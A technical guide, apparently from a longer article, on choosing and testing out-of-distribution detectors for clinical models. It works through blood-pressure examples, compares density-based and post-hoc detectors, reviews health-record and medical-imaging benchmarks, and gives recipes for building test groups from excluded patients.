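M = (z<sub>1</sub>² − 2r z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>²) / (1 − r²).

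For 135/85, both z values are 1, and M = (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 1.1. For 135/65, z<sub>2</sub> is −1, and M = (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10. If the training data follow a normal distribution, 57% of them have a larger M than the first patient, and 0.7% have a larger M than the second.

A detector's performance depends heavily on which layers of the network it uses. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted weights to Mahalanobis scores from four parts of an image network. Early layers got the most weight for some shifts in tissue images, middle layers for surgical images and late layers for everyday photographs. The best weights also changed with the OOD images used to fit them, so a layer chosen for one kind of shift may be the wrong one for another.

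The k-nearest-neighbours detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It stores φ for all the training cases and scores a new case by its distance to the kth closest:

N(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x<sub>(k)</sub>)‖.

A nearest-neighbour detector helps when the training data form separate clusters. If a unit treats only newborns and the elderly, its average patient is about 40 years old, and a Mahalanobis detector with a single mean would score a 40-year-old as entirely typical. A nearest-neighbour detector would score the same patient as unusual, because the closest patients in the training data are decades younger or older.

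Local Outlier Factor (LOF) also uses neighbours but allows for some clusters being looser than others. It estimates the local density around a case as the inverse of the average distance to its k nearest neighbours. If the distance to a neighbour is shorter than that neighbour's distance to its own kth neighbour, LOF uses the longer distance instead. The novelty score is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the case. Suppose patients recovering from routine surgery lie about 1 unit apart and trauma patients, who vary more, lie about 5 units apart. A new patient 4 units from the nearest surgical patients scores 4, while one 4 units from the nearest trauma patients scores 1, which is normal. The k-nearest-neighbours detector would give both patients a score of 4.

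### Rebuilding a record from a summary

Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) assumes that a few hidden quantities produce most of the variation in a record, and that the rest is noise of equal size in every direction. It finds the directions in which the training data vary most, stores them in a matrix W, and estimates the leftover variance, σ². The data then have a normal distribution with covariance C = WW<sup>T</sup> + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and the novelty score is the negative log density:

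−ln p(x) = ½[(x − μ)<sup>T</sup> C<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ) + ln det C + D ln 2π], with D features.

Only the first term differs between patients, so PPCA ranks them by a Mahalanobis distance, but with a simplified covariance matrix that takes less data to estimate. For the Amsterdam discharge task, Zadorozhny and colleagues used 19 directions for 56 features.

Autoencoders also summarize the record, but they use neural networks, so they can capture nonlinear relationships between features, which PPCA cannot. Their usual novelty score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the record rebuilt from its summary. A variational autoencoder compresses each record to a range of possible summaries instead of a single one, and developers often use the same score for it.

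The blood pressure example shows how rebuilding error can miss extreme values. A very simple autoencoder might store only the average of z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> and rebuild both pressures from it. It reproduces 135/85 exactly but rebuilds 135/65 as 120/75, and the error of 2 reveals the unusual pair. It also reproduces 195/125 exactly, because both pressures are five standard deviations high. That reading is a medical emergency, and PPCA gives it a distance of 28, but its rebuilding error is zero. Real autoencoders are less exact, but Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* that a model can likewise rebuild an abnormality in a medical image faithfully and so miss it.

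Krumpl and colleagues designed their detector, PRISM, to catch both kinds of oddity. It joins features from early and late layers into one list, finds the main directions of variation, and multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared distance outside them. Multiplying is questionable because an image that is extreme in only one respect could get a modest score. In the blood pressure example, 135/65 has no distance along the main direction and 195/125 has none outside it, so both would score zero, although exact zeros are unlikely among hundreds of network features.

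### Why density models can prefer the wrong data

A normalizing flow learns a reversible function g that turns the training data into a standard normal distribution, and computes the density of a new record from

ln p(x) = ln p<sub>Z</sub>(g(x)) + ln |det ∂g/∂x|.

The first term measures how ordinary the transformed record is. The second corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x, just as taking the logarithm of creatinine required multiplying each density by the creatinine level. The novelty score is −ln p(x). Unlike PPCA, a flow can represent distributions that are curved or have several peaks.

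Despite this flexibility, a flow can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. In a well-known example, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a likelier image, and got 3.46 for new animal and vehicle photographs but 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the difference averaged about 3,300 bits per image. A detector using this score would have ranked the house numbers as more familiar. Variational autoencoders and another type of density model failed in the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood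 to the animals and vehicles.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, which favoured the house numbers. But the problem persisted in flows that stretch every input by the same amount, and there they could partly explain it by the variances of the two sets of images. For example, suppose training images have 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a typical image from the mean is about 1,000. An image with every feature at exactly 0 has a density about e<sup>500</sup> times higher, although no training image resembles it. OOD images that vary less than the training images can fall in this high-density region near the mean. A Mahalanobis or PPCA score can miss them for the same reason, because it is lowest at the mean.

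Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows fail because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which most structured images share, and little about what an image shows. Glow, a normalizing flow, also performed poorly when Abdi and colleagues tested it on six medical collections, with an average AUROC of 0.56 for new classes and 0.35 for other kinds of image. A detector that checked whether an image's likelihood behaved as it does for typical training images averaged 0.77 and 0.86.

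Zadorozhny and colleagues suspect that tables of measurements are less affected by this problem because they have no neighbouring pixels, and a flow was among their most consistent detectors on the Amsterdam data. However, the flow trained on cardiovascular patients did worse than guessing at detecting patients from other units. A flow is a reasonable candidate for records, provided that the developers check whether it rates unfamiliar patients as more typical than familiar ones. For raw images, there is little reason to shortlist a flow that uses likelihood alone.

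### Categorical features and missing values

Flows assume continuous data. Developers can make pixel values continuous by adding a little random noise to each whole number, but this makes no sense for unordered categories such as wards or diagnoses. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that their flow was poor at detecting one group of patients because many of the dataset's features were categorical (84 of 150). The explanation is plausible, but the group contained only four patients.

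A Mahalanobis distance on the raw record also has trouble, because a single rare binary feature can make it very large. Suppose 1% of the training patients take a certain drug, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The variance of this feature is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the other features are uncorrelated with it, taking the drug adds 0.99²/0.0099 = 99 to a patient's squared distance, about as much as a laboratory value ten standard deviations from the mean would add.

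Developers could use a model designed for mixed data, such as HI-VAE, a variational autoencoder that treats each type of feature differently. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that it did far worse than an ordinary variational autoencoder, but their data consisted largely of numerical summaries, so it had little chance to benefit from handling mixed types. If the downstream model is a neural network, developers could also measure distance on its internal features, which are continuous even when the inputs are not. A simple rule that flags any category absent from the training data is useful with either approach.

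Missing values get much less attention in this research than in hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose variables that hospitals record for most patients and then excluded any patient who was missing one, so a developer can't tell from their results how the detectors would perform on incomplete records.

All the formulas above need a complete record, and filling in missing values can create or hide novelty. For example, a patient might have a systolic pressure of 150 and no diastolic reading. The systolic value is two standard deviations high, which alone gives a squared distance of 4. If the software fills in the average diastolic pressure of 75, the distance rises to 4/0.36 = 11, because 150/75 is an unlikely pair. That is higher than the distance for 135/65, which is a truly odd reading. A completely empty record, with every gap filled by an average, lands exactly on the mean and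 gets the lowest possible score.

Missing features are easy to handle with PPCA and Mahalanobis detectors on the raw record, because one can delete those features from the mean and the covariance matrix and compute the distance from the rest. The distances grow with the number of features, so one then has to convert them to a common scale. Autoencoders and flows in their usual form don't allow this. Another option is to add features that record whether a value was measured, as the Amsterdam dataset does for troponin and cardiac output. A detector can then learn which gaps are normal, but it may also raise alarms at a hospital that orders more tests.

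### Number of features, sample size and class balance

Extra features can hide a real abnormality. For D independent, normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distances of ordinary patients average D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). A laboratory value five standard deviations from its mean adds about 25 to the squared distance. With 5 features, that is nearly 8 standard deviations of the squared distance. With 56 features it is 2.4, and with 512 it is only 0.8, so the patient no longer stands out. Extra features affect nearest-neighbour distances in a similar way. Kernel density estimators, which estimate a density by placing a small bump on every training case, work well with a handful of features, but their performance deteriorates exponentially as the number grows.

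PPCA and autoencoders are less affected because they compress the record first. Choosing features by hand also helps, and the Amsterdam team cut 5,269 features to 56. However, a detector cannot detect changes in the removed features.

Small samples most affect detectors that estimate many parameters. A covariance matrix for D features has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 1,596 for 56 features and 131,328 for 512. With fewer training cases than features, the matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis formula fails. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has no correlations. This makes the estimate more stable but weakens the signal from odd combinations of values. If the simple matrix gets a quarter of the weight in the blood pressure example, the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the distance for 135/65 falls from 10 to 5.

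Removing the correlations altogether usually goes too far. *CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tried this on its own detector, and the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.80 on tissue images and from 0.65 to 0.58 on chest X-rays with unfamiliar findings.

Large samples are a problem mainly for LOF, which becomes slow and needs a lot of memory because it compares each case with its neighbours among all the training cases. The k-nearest-neighbours detector also has to search all the training cases.

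Class balance affects almost every detector. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned to intensive care, so a density model learns mostly from patients who did well, and it may flag the others as novel just because they are rare. Zadorozhny and colleagues considered fitting a separate density to each class but objected that one would have to predict a patient's class before checking whether the prediction could be trusted. The Mahalanobis detector avoids this by using the distance to the nearest class mean. However, its shared covariance matrix still comes mostly from the larger class, and a mean based on a few dozen patients is unreliable. For the k-nearest-neighbours detector, k should be well below the size of the smallest class. If k is 50 and a disease has 30 training cases, at least 20 of the neighbours of even a typical case must come from other classes.

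### Access to the model and its training data

A hospital that buys a model may see only its final probabilities, which are all that the maximum softmax probability detector needs. The energy detector needs the logits, which the hospital can't recover from the probabilities because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Mahalanobis and k-nearest-neighbours detectors need access to the internal layers to use the network's features, and some models, such as logistic regression, have no internal layers. Density-based detectors don't use the downstream model, but they do need records like the ones it was trained on.

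*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) notes that k-nearest neighbours and LOF need the training data, or features computed from them, wherever the detector runs, and that privacy rules, contracts or the size of the data may prevent developers from sending them to the hospital. A Mahalanobis detector needs only the class means and the covariance matrix, and PPCA, autoencoders and flows need only their fitted parameters.

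Wagner and colleagues object that such summaries lose detail, and propose a way to compare a scan with the original training images while both stay where they are. For each new scan, the hospital and the developer jointly train a small classifier to tell that one scan from the training images:

1. The developer starts from the downstream model's weights and sends a copy to the hospital.
2. The hospital trains its copy to answer "new scan", using only the scan in question. The developer trains another copy to answer "training image", using the training images.
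3. The hospital sends back its weights, and the developer averages the two copies, giving its own a weight of 0.8.
4. They repeat this until the classifier has recognised the scan several times in a row and gets at least 85% of the training images right.

The fewer rounds of training it takes to separate a scan from the developer's training images, the more novel the scan, because unusual images are easier to separate. In a variant, the developer uses only training images from the class that the downstream model predicted. The method's inventors report that it did well on 12 tasks in skin images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and tissue slides. But each scan requires new training, and the developer's computers have to take part in every check. The hospital also sends out weights trained on a single patient's image, so it would need to establish how much they reveal about that patient.

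### Features from pretrained medical models

A hospital with a few hundred images can use features from a larger model. Islam and colleagues used two medical vision-language models, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, trained on images paired with text. Their detector, CLASP, leaves these models unchanged. It compares each image with short descriptions of the familiar classes at several layers, combines these similarities with 32 compressed image features, and computes a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage. They used 1,815 tissue images as the familiar data in one experiment and 848 brain scans in another.

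CLASP recognised children's chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 when the familiar X-rays came from a different collection. For X-rays with findings absent from the familiar set, its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66. It also separated healthy brain scans from scans showing a glioma almost perfectly, but all the healthy scans came from one collection and all the glioma scans from another, so it may have recognised the collection rather than the tumour.

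A plain Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained model's image features is a sensible detector to try first. It came close to CLASP in several tests and beat it on tissue images with BioMedCLIP, 0.73 to 0.71. Scores based on how confidently the pretrained model matched an image to a description were below 0.5 on the same images.

A model trained on other data has to suit the images at hand. Abdi and colleagues' detector uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to a new image in five steps and records the network's estimate of the noise at each step. It combines the size of these estimates with how quickly they change, and flags the image if the result is unusual compared with those for familiar images. On a collection of blood cells, a network trained on everyday photographs had an AUROC of 0.60 for detecting new classes, while one trained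 on about 90,000 tissue images reached 0.90 and one trained on a more varied mixture of colour medical images reached 0.78. The tissue network also beat networks trained on fewer than about 10,000 blood cell images.

OOD is defined relative to a model's training data. If a company hasn't disclosed the training data for its pretrained model, nobody outside the company can compare an input with them. Developers can instead choose a reference set, as Islam and colleagues did with their familiar images, and flag inputs that differ from it. But a flag shows only that an input differs from the reference set, and the model may have been trained on thousands of similar cases or none.

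Undisclosed training data can also make test results misleading. Suppose a hospital withholds a rare disease to use as an OOD test group, but the borrowed model was trained on published images of that disease. Its features may then separate the disease far better than they would a disease new to medicine. Images collected after the model's release are a safer test, as long as some of them show conditions absent from its training data.

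### A shortlist

These suggestions are based on how the detectors work and are only a starting point for testing. The simple baseline matters because a complicated detector that can't beat it isn't worth maintaining.

| Property of the data or setting | Candidates | Cheap baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly continuous records, tens of features, thousands of patients | PPCA, autoencoder, normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance on the raw record |
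| Many categorical features | Mahalanobis or k-nearest neighbours on the downstream network's features; a variational autoencoder for mixed data | Rule that flags unseen categories and impossible values |
| Many missing values | PPCA on the recorded features; autoencoder with features that mark the gaps | Number of missing values |
| Hundreds of features, few patients | PPCA with few directions; Mahalanobis with shrinkage | Largest deviation of any single feature |
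| Rare classes | Mahalanobis with class means; k-nearest neighbours with a small k | Mahalanobis with a single mean |
| Images, with access to the model's layers | Mahalanobis at several layers; k-nearest neighbours | Maximum softmax probability |
| Few images | Mahalanobis with shrinkage on pretrained medical features; pretrained diffusion model | Distribution of brightness in the image |
| Only the model's probabilities visible | PPCA or autoencoder fitted to a reference set; for images, Mahalanobis on pretrained features | Maximum softmax probability |
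| Training data cannot leave the developer | Mahalanobis or PPCA, sent as fitted parameters; DIsoN for images | Maximum softmax probability |

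## Can a published benchmark settle the choice?

Researchers build a benchmark by running many detectors on the same datasets and ranking them. A hospital could adopt the top-ranked detector without running its own tests if the ranking held everywhere. The large benchmarks for health records and medical images each cover several datasets, so readers can check how much the ranking changes from one dataset to another.

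### Uncertainty scores on intensive-care records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a mortality model's uncertainty could be used to detect unfamiliar patients. They used American intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston hospital, and eICU, which covers many hospitals. Their models predicted death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They calculated six statistics for each of 14 measurements over seven stretches of time, which gave the models 588 input features.

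The models included logistic regression, single neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network and three kinds of ensemble. Two density-based detectors, PPCA and an autoencoder, were the baselines. The researchers then worked with medical professionals to choose groups of patients that a hospital might encounter for the first time, such as newborns, elective admissions, or people with epilepsy or kidney failure. They removed each group from the training data and tested whether the detectors could identify its patients as out-of-distribution.

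Only the newborns stood out from the training patients. Every method failed to separate the other groups, although PPCA and the autoencoder came closer than the uncertainty scores.

The researchers also corrupted records by multiplying one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the models became more confident as the error grew, so their AUROCs fell far below 0.5. PPCA, the autoencoder, the Bayesian network and one of the ensembles did not have this problem. But the Bayesian network was poor at its main task, predicting death, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63, against about 0.84 for an ordinary network. The Bayesian network and that ensemble also did well at recognising eICU patients after training on MIMIC-III, but failed to recognise MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU.

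The density-based detectors PPCA and the autoencoder were best at telling the two collections apart in both directions, but the mortality models worked well on either collection, so the shift did them little harm. The models did worse on emergency admissions, where their AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74, and their uncertainty was barely better than chance at detecting these patients. A hospital that mainly wants warnings of likely errors would learn more from how detectors perform on emergency admissions than from how well they separate the two collections.

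### A wider comparison of detectors for records

In their 2023 benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared 7 density-based and 17 post-hoc detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston collection. They attached each post-hoc detector to three models that predicted death in hospital: a simple network, a ResNet (which adds shortcuts between layers) and a transformer (which weighs the features against one another). Including the density-based detectors, they tested 58 setups.

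For far-OOD patients, they trained on one collection and tested on the other. For near-OOD patients, they split a single collection, for example by training only on patients over 70 or only on those in the cardiovascular unit. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over five runs:

| Detector | Trained on eICU, flags MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, flags eICU | MIMIC-IV, flags other care units | MIMIC-IV, flags younger patients |
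|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| PPCA | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis, simple network | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis, transformer | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| k-nearest neighbours, simple network | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| k-nearest neighbours, ResNet | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
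| k-nearest neighbours, transformer | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Maximum softmax, simple network | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Maximum softmax, ResNet | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Maximum softmax, transformer | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The AUROC of 0.13 for maximum softmax means that the simple network was usually more confident about patients from the other collection than about its own. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.87 but lower the one for care units from 0.66 to 0.34. A developer can't know whether to reverse the score without testing it on the shift in question.

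The earlier preference for density-based detectors came from comparing them with scores based on a model's uncertainty. Those comparisons show little about post-hoc detectors that measure distance inside the network. One such detector, Mahalanobis, averaged 0.983 over the two far-OOD tests on the ResNet, level with the density-based PPCA. Some density-based detectors did badly, and the flow was the worst of all 58 combinations at recognising patients from other care units.

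For records, it matters more whether a detector compares the patient with the training data or relies on the model's confidence than whether it is density-based or post-hoc. This is only a tendency, because k-nearest neighbours, which compares patients with the training data, scored only 0.65 on one of the far-OOD tests with the simple network.

Changing the downstream model can also change how the detectors rank. On patients from other care units, k-nearest neighbours ranked first of the 17 post-hoc detectors with the simple network, joint 13th with the ResNet and second with the transformer. A more accurate downstream model doesn't always improve detection. The transformer predicted deaths best of the three in both collections, but the Mahalanobis detector did worse with it than with the ResNet on both far-OOD tests. A developer who replaces the downstream model therefore has to compare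 the post-hoc detectors again.

Average scores also don't show how much a detector varies from one training run to the next. On patients from other care units, the ordinary variational autoencoder averaged 0.80 and HI-VAE, the version for mixed data, averaged 0.79. But HI-VAE's score varied by about 0.13 between runs, compared with about 0.01 for the ordinary version, so a hospital that trains HI-VAE once could end up with a detector much worse than the average.

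The near-perfect far-OOD scores also call for caution. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prepared the two collections with different software, and the features included how many times staff had taken each measurement. Some detectors may therefore have picked up differences in record-keeping rather than anything unusual about the patients. Those differences can still be worth flagging, but detecting them is little evidence that a detector would notice a new kind of patient at the same hospital.

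### Why some groups are nearly impossible to detect

When the researchers split either collection by age, the AUROCs of all 58 combinations were between 0.44 and 0.57. Splitting by sex gave similar results. The groups may overlap too much for the detectors to separate them, so these results don't necessarily mean the detectors are useless.

Ulmer and colleagues found that even groups with many significantly different features could be scattered among the training patients. Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a detector can recognise individual patients from a group. Suppose a group's average heart rate is 0.2 standard deviations higher than the training patients', with the same spread. With 1,000 patients in the group and 10,000 in the training data, the difference is about six standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence that the averages differ. But a random patient from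 the group has a higher heart rate than a random training patient only 56% of the time, so a detector that used heart rate as its score would have an AUROC of 0.56. Collecting more patients would make the difference more significant without changing the AUROC.

More features don't necessarily help. Suppose 25 independent features are each 0.2 standard deviations higher in the new group. A classifier trained on labelled patients from both groups could combine these differences and reach an AUROC of 0.76. A Mahalanobis detector is fitted only to the training patients, so it treats high and low values the same, and its AUROC would be about 0.54.

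An AUROC near 0.5 can therefore mean that the groups are almost identical or that the detector measures the wrong thing. Developers can find out which by training a classifier to separate the two groups and testing it on patients it hasn't seen. If even a good classifier can't separate them, comparing them is of little use for choosing between detectors. If the classifier succeeds, a better detector might too.

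Overlap explains only part of the poor results. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also multiplied single features by 10, which should usually make a record look wrong. The best detector, LOF, reached 0.84 on eICU and 0.78 on MIMIC-IV. Multiplying by 1,000 raised the best scores to 0.92 and 0.87. These scores may have stayed below 1 partly because multiplying a zero leaves it unchanged, but the gap between the scores for the two factors shows that the detectors missed many of the smaller errors.

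### Early benchmarks for medical images

Cao and colleagues (2020) compared eight post-hoc detectors and eight that need extra training, on chest X-rays, photographs of the back of the eye and tissue images. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, the post-hoc detectors were all basic, and most of the tests used a single OOD dataset or had no near-OOD images. Some tests used everyday photographs, which poorly represent the images a hospital would send to a medical model by mistake.

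The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge supplied brain MRIs of healthy adults and abdominal CT scans as familiar data, then tested detectors on scans with artificial damage or unfamiliar conditions. Performance varied so much between kinds of anomaly that Gutbrod and colleagues concluded that no entry was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

Both benchmarks left out segmentation models. Vasiliuk and colleagues (2023) covered these, using lung-nodule and schwannoma scans. They measured the false-positive rate at a fixed 95% setting. Researchers define this measure in more than one way, but lower is always better. The best detector not designed for segmentation averaged 0.59, and the best one designed for it averaged 0.31. Neither is good enough to rely on, and the difference suggests that a ranking from classification may be a bad starting point for a segmentation model. Their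 own brightness-based detector, IHF, did at least as well as both.

### OpenMIBOOD

Gutbrod and colleagues built the broadest of these image benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD, in 2025. It tests 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets, arranged around three classification models:

- **Tissue:** a model that distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue. Near-OOD images show other types of cancer, some of them in dogs, and far-OOD images show cell samples prepared with other stains.
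- **Surgery:** a model that recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder removal. Near-OOD images come from other operations or show other instruments, and far-OOD images show bowel polyps and cataract surgery.
- **Brain MRI:** a model that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. Near-OOD scans show strokes or gliomas, or are CT scans, and far-OOD scans show the heart or abdomen.

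The researchers also ran the detectors on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table shows near-OOD results for ten of the 24 detectors. It gives each detector's AUROC on the medical images, with its rank among the 24 in brackets. The last column ranks the detectors by their false-positive rate on the photographs at the 95% setting.

| Detector | What its score uses | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI | Rank on photographs |
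|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Mahalanobis distances at many layers | 0.92 (1) | 0.97 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 23 |
| ViM | Unusual directions in the last layer, plus the logits | 0.63 (4) | 0.81 (2) | 0.98 (2) | 17 |
| Residual | Unusual directions in the last layer | 0.66 (2) | 0.77 (3) | 0.97 (4) | 24 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance in the last layer | 0.63 (3) | 0.76 (4) | 0.96 (5) | 21 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance in the last layer | 0.62 (6) | 0.55 (9) | 0.98 (3) | 15 |
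| NNGuide | Energy, adjusted by similarity to training images | 0.60 (8) | 0.38 (24) | 0.57 (15) | 8 |
| Energy | Logits | 0.57 (12) | 0.40 (20) | 0.49 (22) | 13 |
| Maximum softmax | Largest probability | 0.56 (16) | 0.50 (13) | 0.54 (joint 16) | 7 |
| SCALE | Energy after rescaling the last layer | 0.56 (18) | 0.39 (23) | 0.84 (7) | 1 |
| OpenMax | Probability of an added "unknown" class | 0.53 (21) | 0.66 (6) | 0.53 (20) | 14 |

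Performance on photographs was a poor guide to performance on medical images. The four best detectors on medical images ranked 17th, 21st, 23rd and 24th on photographs, and SCALE, the best on photographs, did worse than guessing on the surgery test. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation between the detectors' published false-positive rates on photographs and their average rates on the three medical tests is −0.36.

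Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and come with fewer classes, so the training images form tighter groups in the network and distance-based detectors work better. They present this explanation as a starting point for research. It is hard to test with these data because the models and kinds of shift changed along with the images.

Detectors based on confidence failed because the surgical model could be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images of robotic surgery on pigs, which were absent from its training data.

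#### Agreement between the medical tests

Four detectors (MDSEns, ViM, Residual and Mahalanobis) took the top four places on both tissue and surgery, and all four were in the top five on brain MRI. The other 20 detectors did not rank consistently across the datasets. The rank correlation between tissue and surgery is 0.26 for all 24 detectors, but −0.27 without the top four. OpenMax, for instance, ranked 21st on tissue, 6th on surgery and 20th on brain MRI. The benchmark therefore gives a developer good reason to try the top four, but no basis for choosing among the rest.

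Many of the gaps are also too small to matter. The tissue test used only 251 familiar images from five slides, so the 0.005 difference between Mahalanobis and ViM could easily be due to chance.

#### The winner's advantages

MDSEns came first on all three tests, but a hospital shouldn't expect it to do as well on its own images. In the benchmark, MDSEns learned how much weight to give each layer from a sample that included OOD images. The researchers set these images aside from the datasets they later used for testing, so MDSEns was fitted to the same kinds of shift it was tested on. They tuned many of the other detectors' settings on such images too. A hospital that doesn't know what its OOD images will look like can't fit or tune a detector this way.

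MDSEns also seems to rely heavily on differences in scanner and stain. Five of the seven near-OOD tissue groups differed from the training images in how laboratories had prepared or scanned them, and its AUROC on these was about 0.99 or higher. The other two came from the same institute and scanner as the training images and differed only in the cancer. On these, its AUROC dropped to 0.72 and 0.74, which was still better than any other detector's. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its overall results as potentially misleading. They explain that early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, which a new scanner often changes.

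Krumpl and colleagues found in 2026 that the best layer weights change with the kind of image and the kind of shift, so a hospital can't simply copy the benchmark's weights.

#### Strange results on surgical images

On lightly smoky surgical images, 21 of the 24 detectors did worse than guessing. The test's design may explain this. All the clear test images came from one operation that was not in the model's training data. The smoky images came from five operations, four of which had also supplied the model's training images. A detector could reasonably rate a clear image of an unfamiliar operation as less like the training data than a slightly smoky image of a familiar one.

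The same unfamiliar operation might explain why 18 of the detectors did worse than guessing on bowel polyps and cataract surgery, which should be easy. If clear images of that operation looked unusual, they would have received high novelty scores and lowered every AUROC. A developer who saw only the averages would attribute the poor results to the detectors.

A paper's description of its results can also differ from its tables, so the two are worth comparing. The text of the OpenMIBOOD paper describes Residual as robust on lightly smoky images and ViM as much worse, but its table gives Residual an AUROC of 0.39 and ViM 0.64.

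### Using a benchmark without trusting its ranking

A benchmark is most useful for drawing up a shortlist. For records, the published results justify trying PPCA, an autoencoder and, if the downstream model is a neural network, a Mahalanobis detector on its internal features. For image classifiers, they justify trying Mahalanobis distances at several layers, Residual and ViM. Simple baselines also belong on the list because they take little compute and sometimes perform best.

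Benchmarks can also reveal weaknesses that a developer should check for. Maximum softmax and energy failed badly on both records and images, so developers should have evidence from their own data before relying on either.

A benchmark can't show which of the shortlisted detectors will work best for a hospital's own model and patients. The ranking changed when researchers swapped the training and test datasets, replaced the downstream network or moved from tissue to surgical data. A hospital will usually differ from the benchmark in several of these ways at once. If one of the tests has the same kind of data as the hospital, a similar model and a similar shift, that test deserves more weight than the overall average. For example, a hospital that expects a new scanner should look at the results for scanner changes, even if the detector that did best there ranks lower overall.

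Azizmalayeri and colleagues and Gutbrod and colleagues have published their code, so developers can run many of the same detectors on their own data without writing each one themselves. Developers still have to supply examples of the patients or images that the hospital needs its detector to flag.

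## How can realistic test groups be built from clinical data?

A hospital that has built a clinical model usually has records of patients the model shouldn't be used on. Before training, researchers write inclusion and exclusion criteria, such as "adults only", and exclude patients who don't meet them. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest using these excluded patients as OOD test groups. If they include too few patients of the kind a developer needs, the developer can remove a group from the training data and use it as a test group instead.

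### Two recipes

The first recipe uses patients whom the criteria already exclude:

1. Train the detector only on patients who meet the criteria, and keep some of these patients aside as an ID test set.
2. Sort the excluded patients into groups by the reason for their exclusion.
3. Compute a novelty score for every excluded patient and every ID test patient.
4. Calculate an AUROC for each group against the same ID test set.

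The second recipe withholds patients who do meet the criteria:

1. Choose a group, such as patients with kidney failure, and remove all of them from the training, validation and ID test data.
2. Train the detector again from the beginning.
3. Score the withheld patients and the ID test patients, and calculate the AUROC.
4. Put the group back and repeat with the next one.

If the detector is post-hoc, developers have to retrain the downstream model in step 2, because its internal features would otherwise still reflect the withheld patients. Developers also have to recalculate anything else derived from the training data, such as the averages used to fill in missing values.

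The second recipe, which withholds groups, takes more computing. Training six detectors five times each takes 30 runs under the first recipe, however many groups there are, but 240 under the second with eight withheld groups. The second recipe also tests a slightly different detector from the one the hospital will use, because the final version will have kidney patients in its training data. Its AUROC estimates how well this type of detector flags patients with a condition absent from its training data.

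Some patients excluded from a dataset make poor OOD test cases. Ulmer and colleagues kept 21,139 of the 61,532 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. The remaining stays, more than 40,000, could in principle have served as OOD cases. But they excluded stays shorter than 48 hours, among others, because their model used 48 hours of measurements. A shorter stay gives an incomplete record, and a detector might flag it for the gaps alone. Sorting patients by the reason for exclusion lets developers drop groups like this, which a simple rule would catch without a detector.

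### Age, treatment and new disease

Zadorozhny and colleagues divide the groups into three types. One type is defined by static criteria, which are traits that stay the same during an admission, such as age group. Children, for example, are an obvious test group for a model trained on adults.

Dynamic criteria concern a patient's current state, such as a treatment or the number of days until discharge. For the discharge model, the Monday record of the ventilated woman from the first example belongs in the OOD group, but her Friday record belongs in the ID group if she is breathing on her own and ready to leave by then. To build such groups, developers need data that follow each patient over time, or at least a record of who received which treatment.

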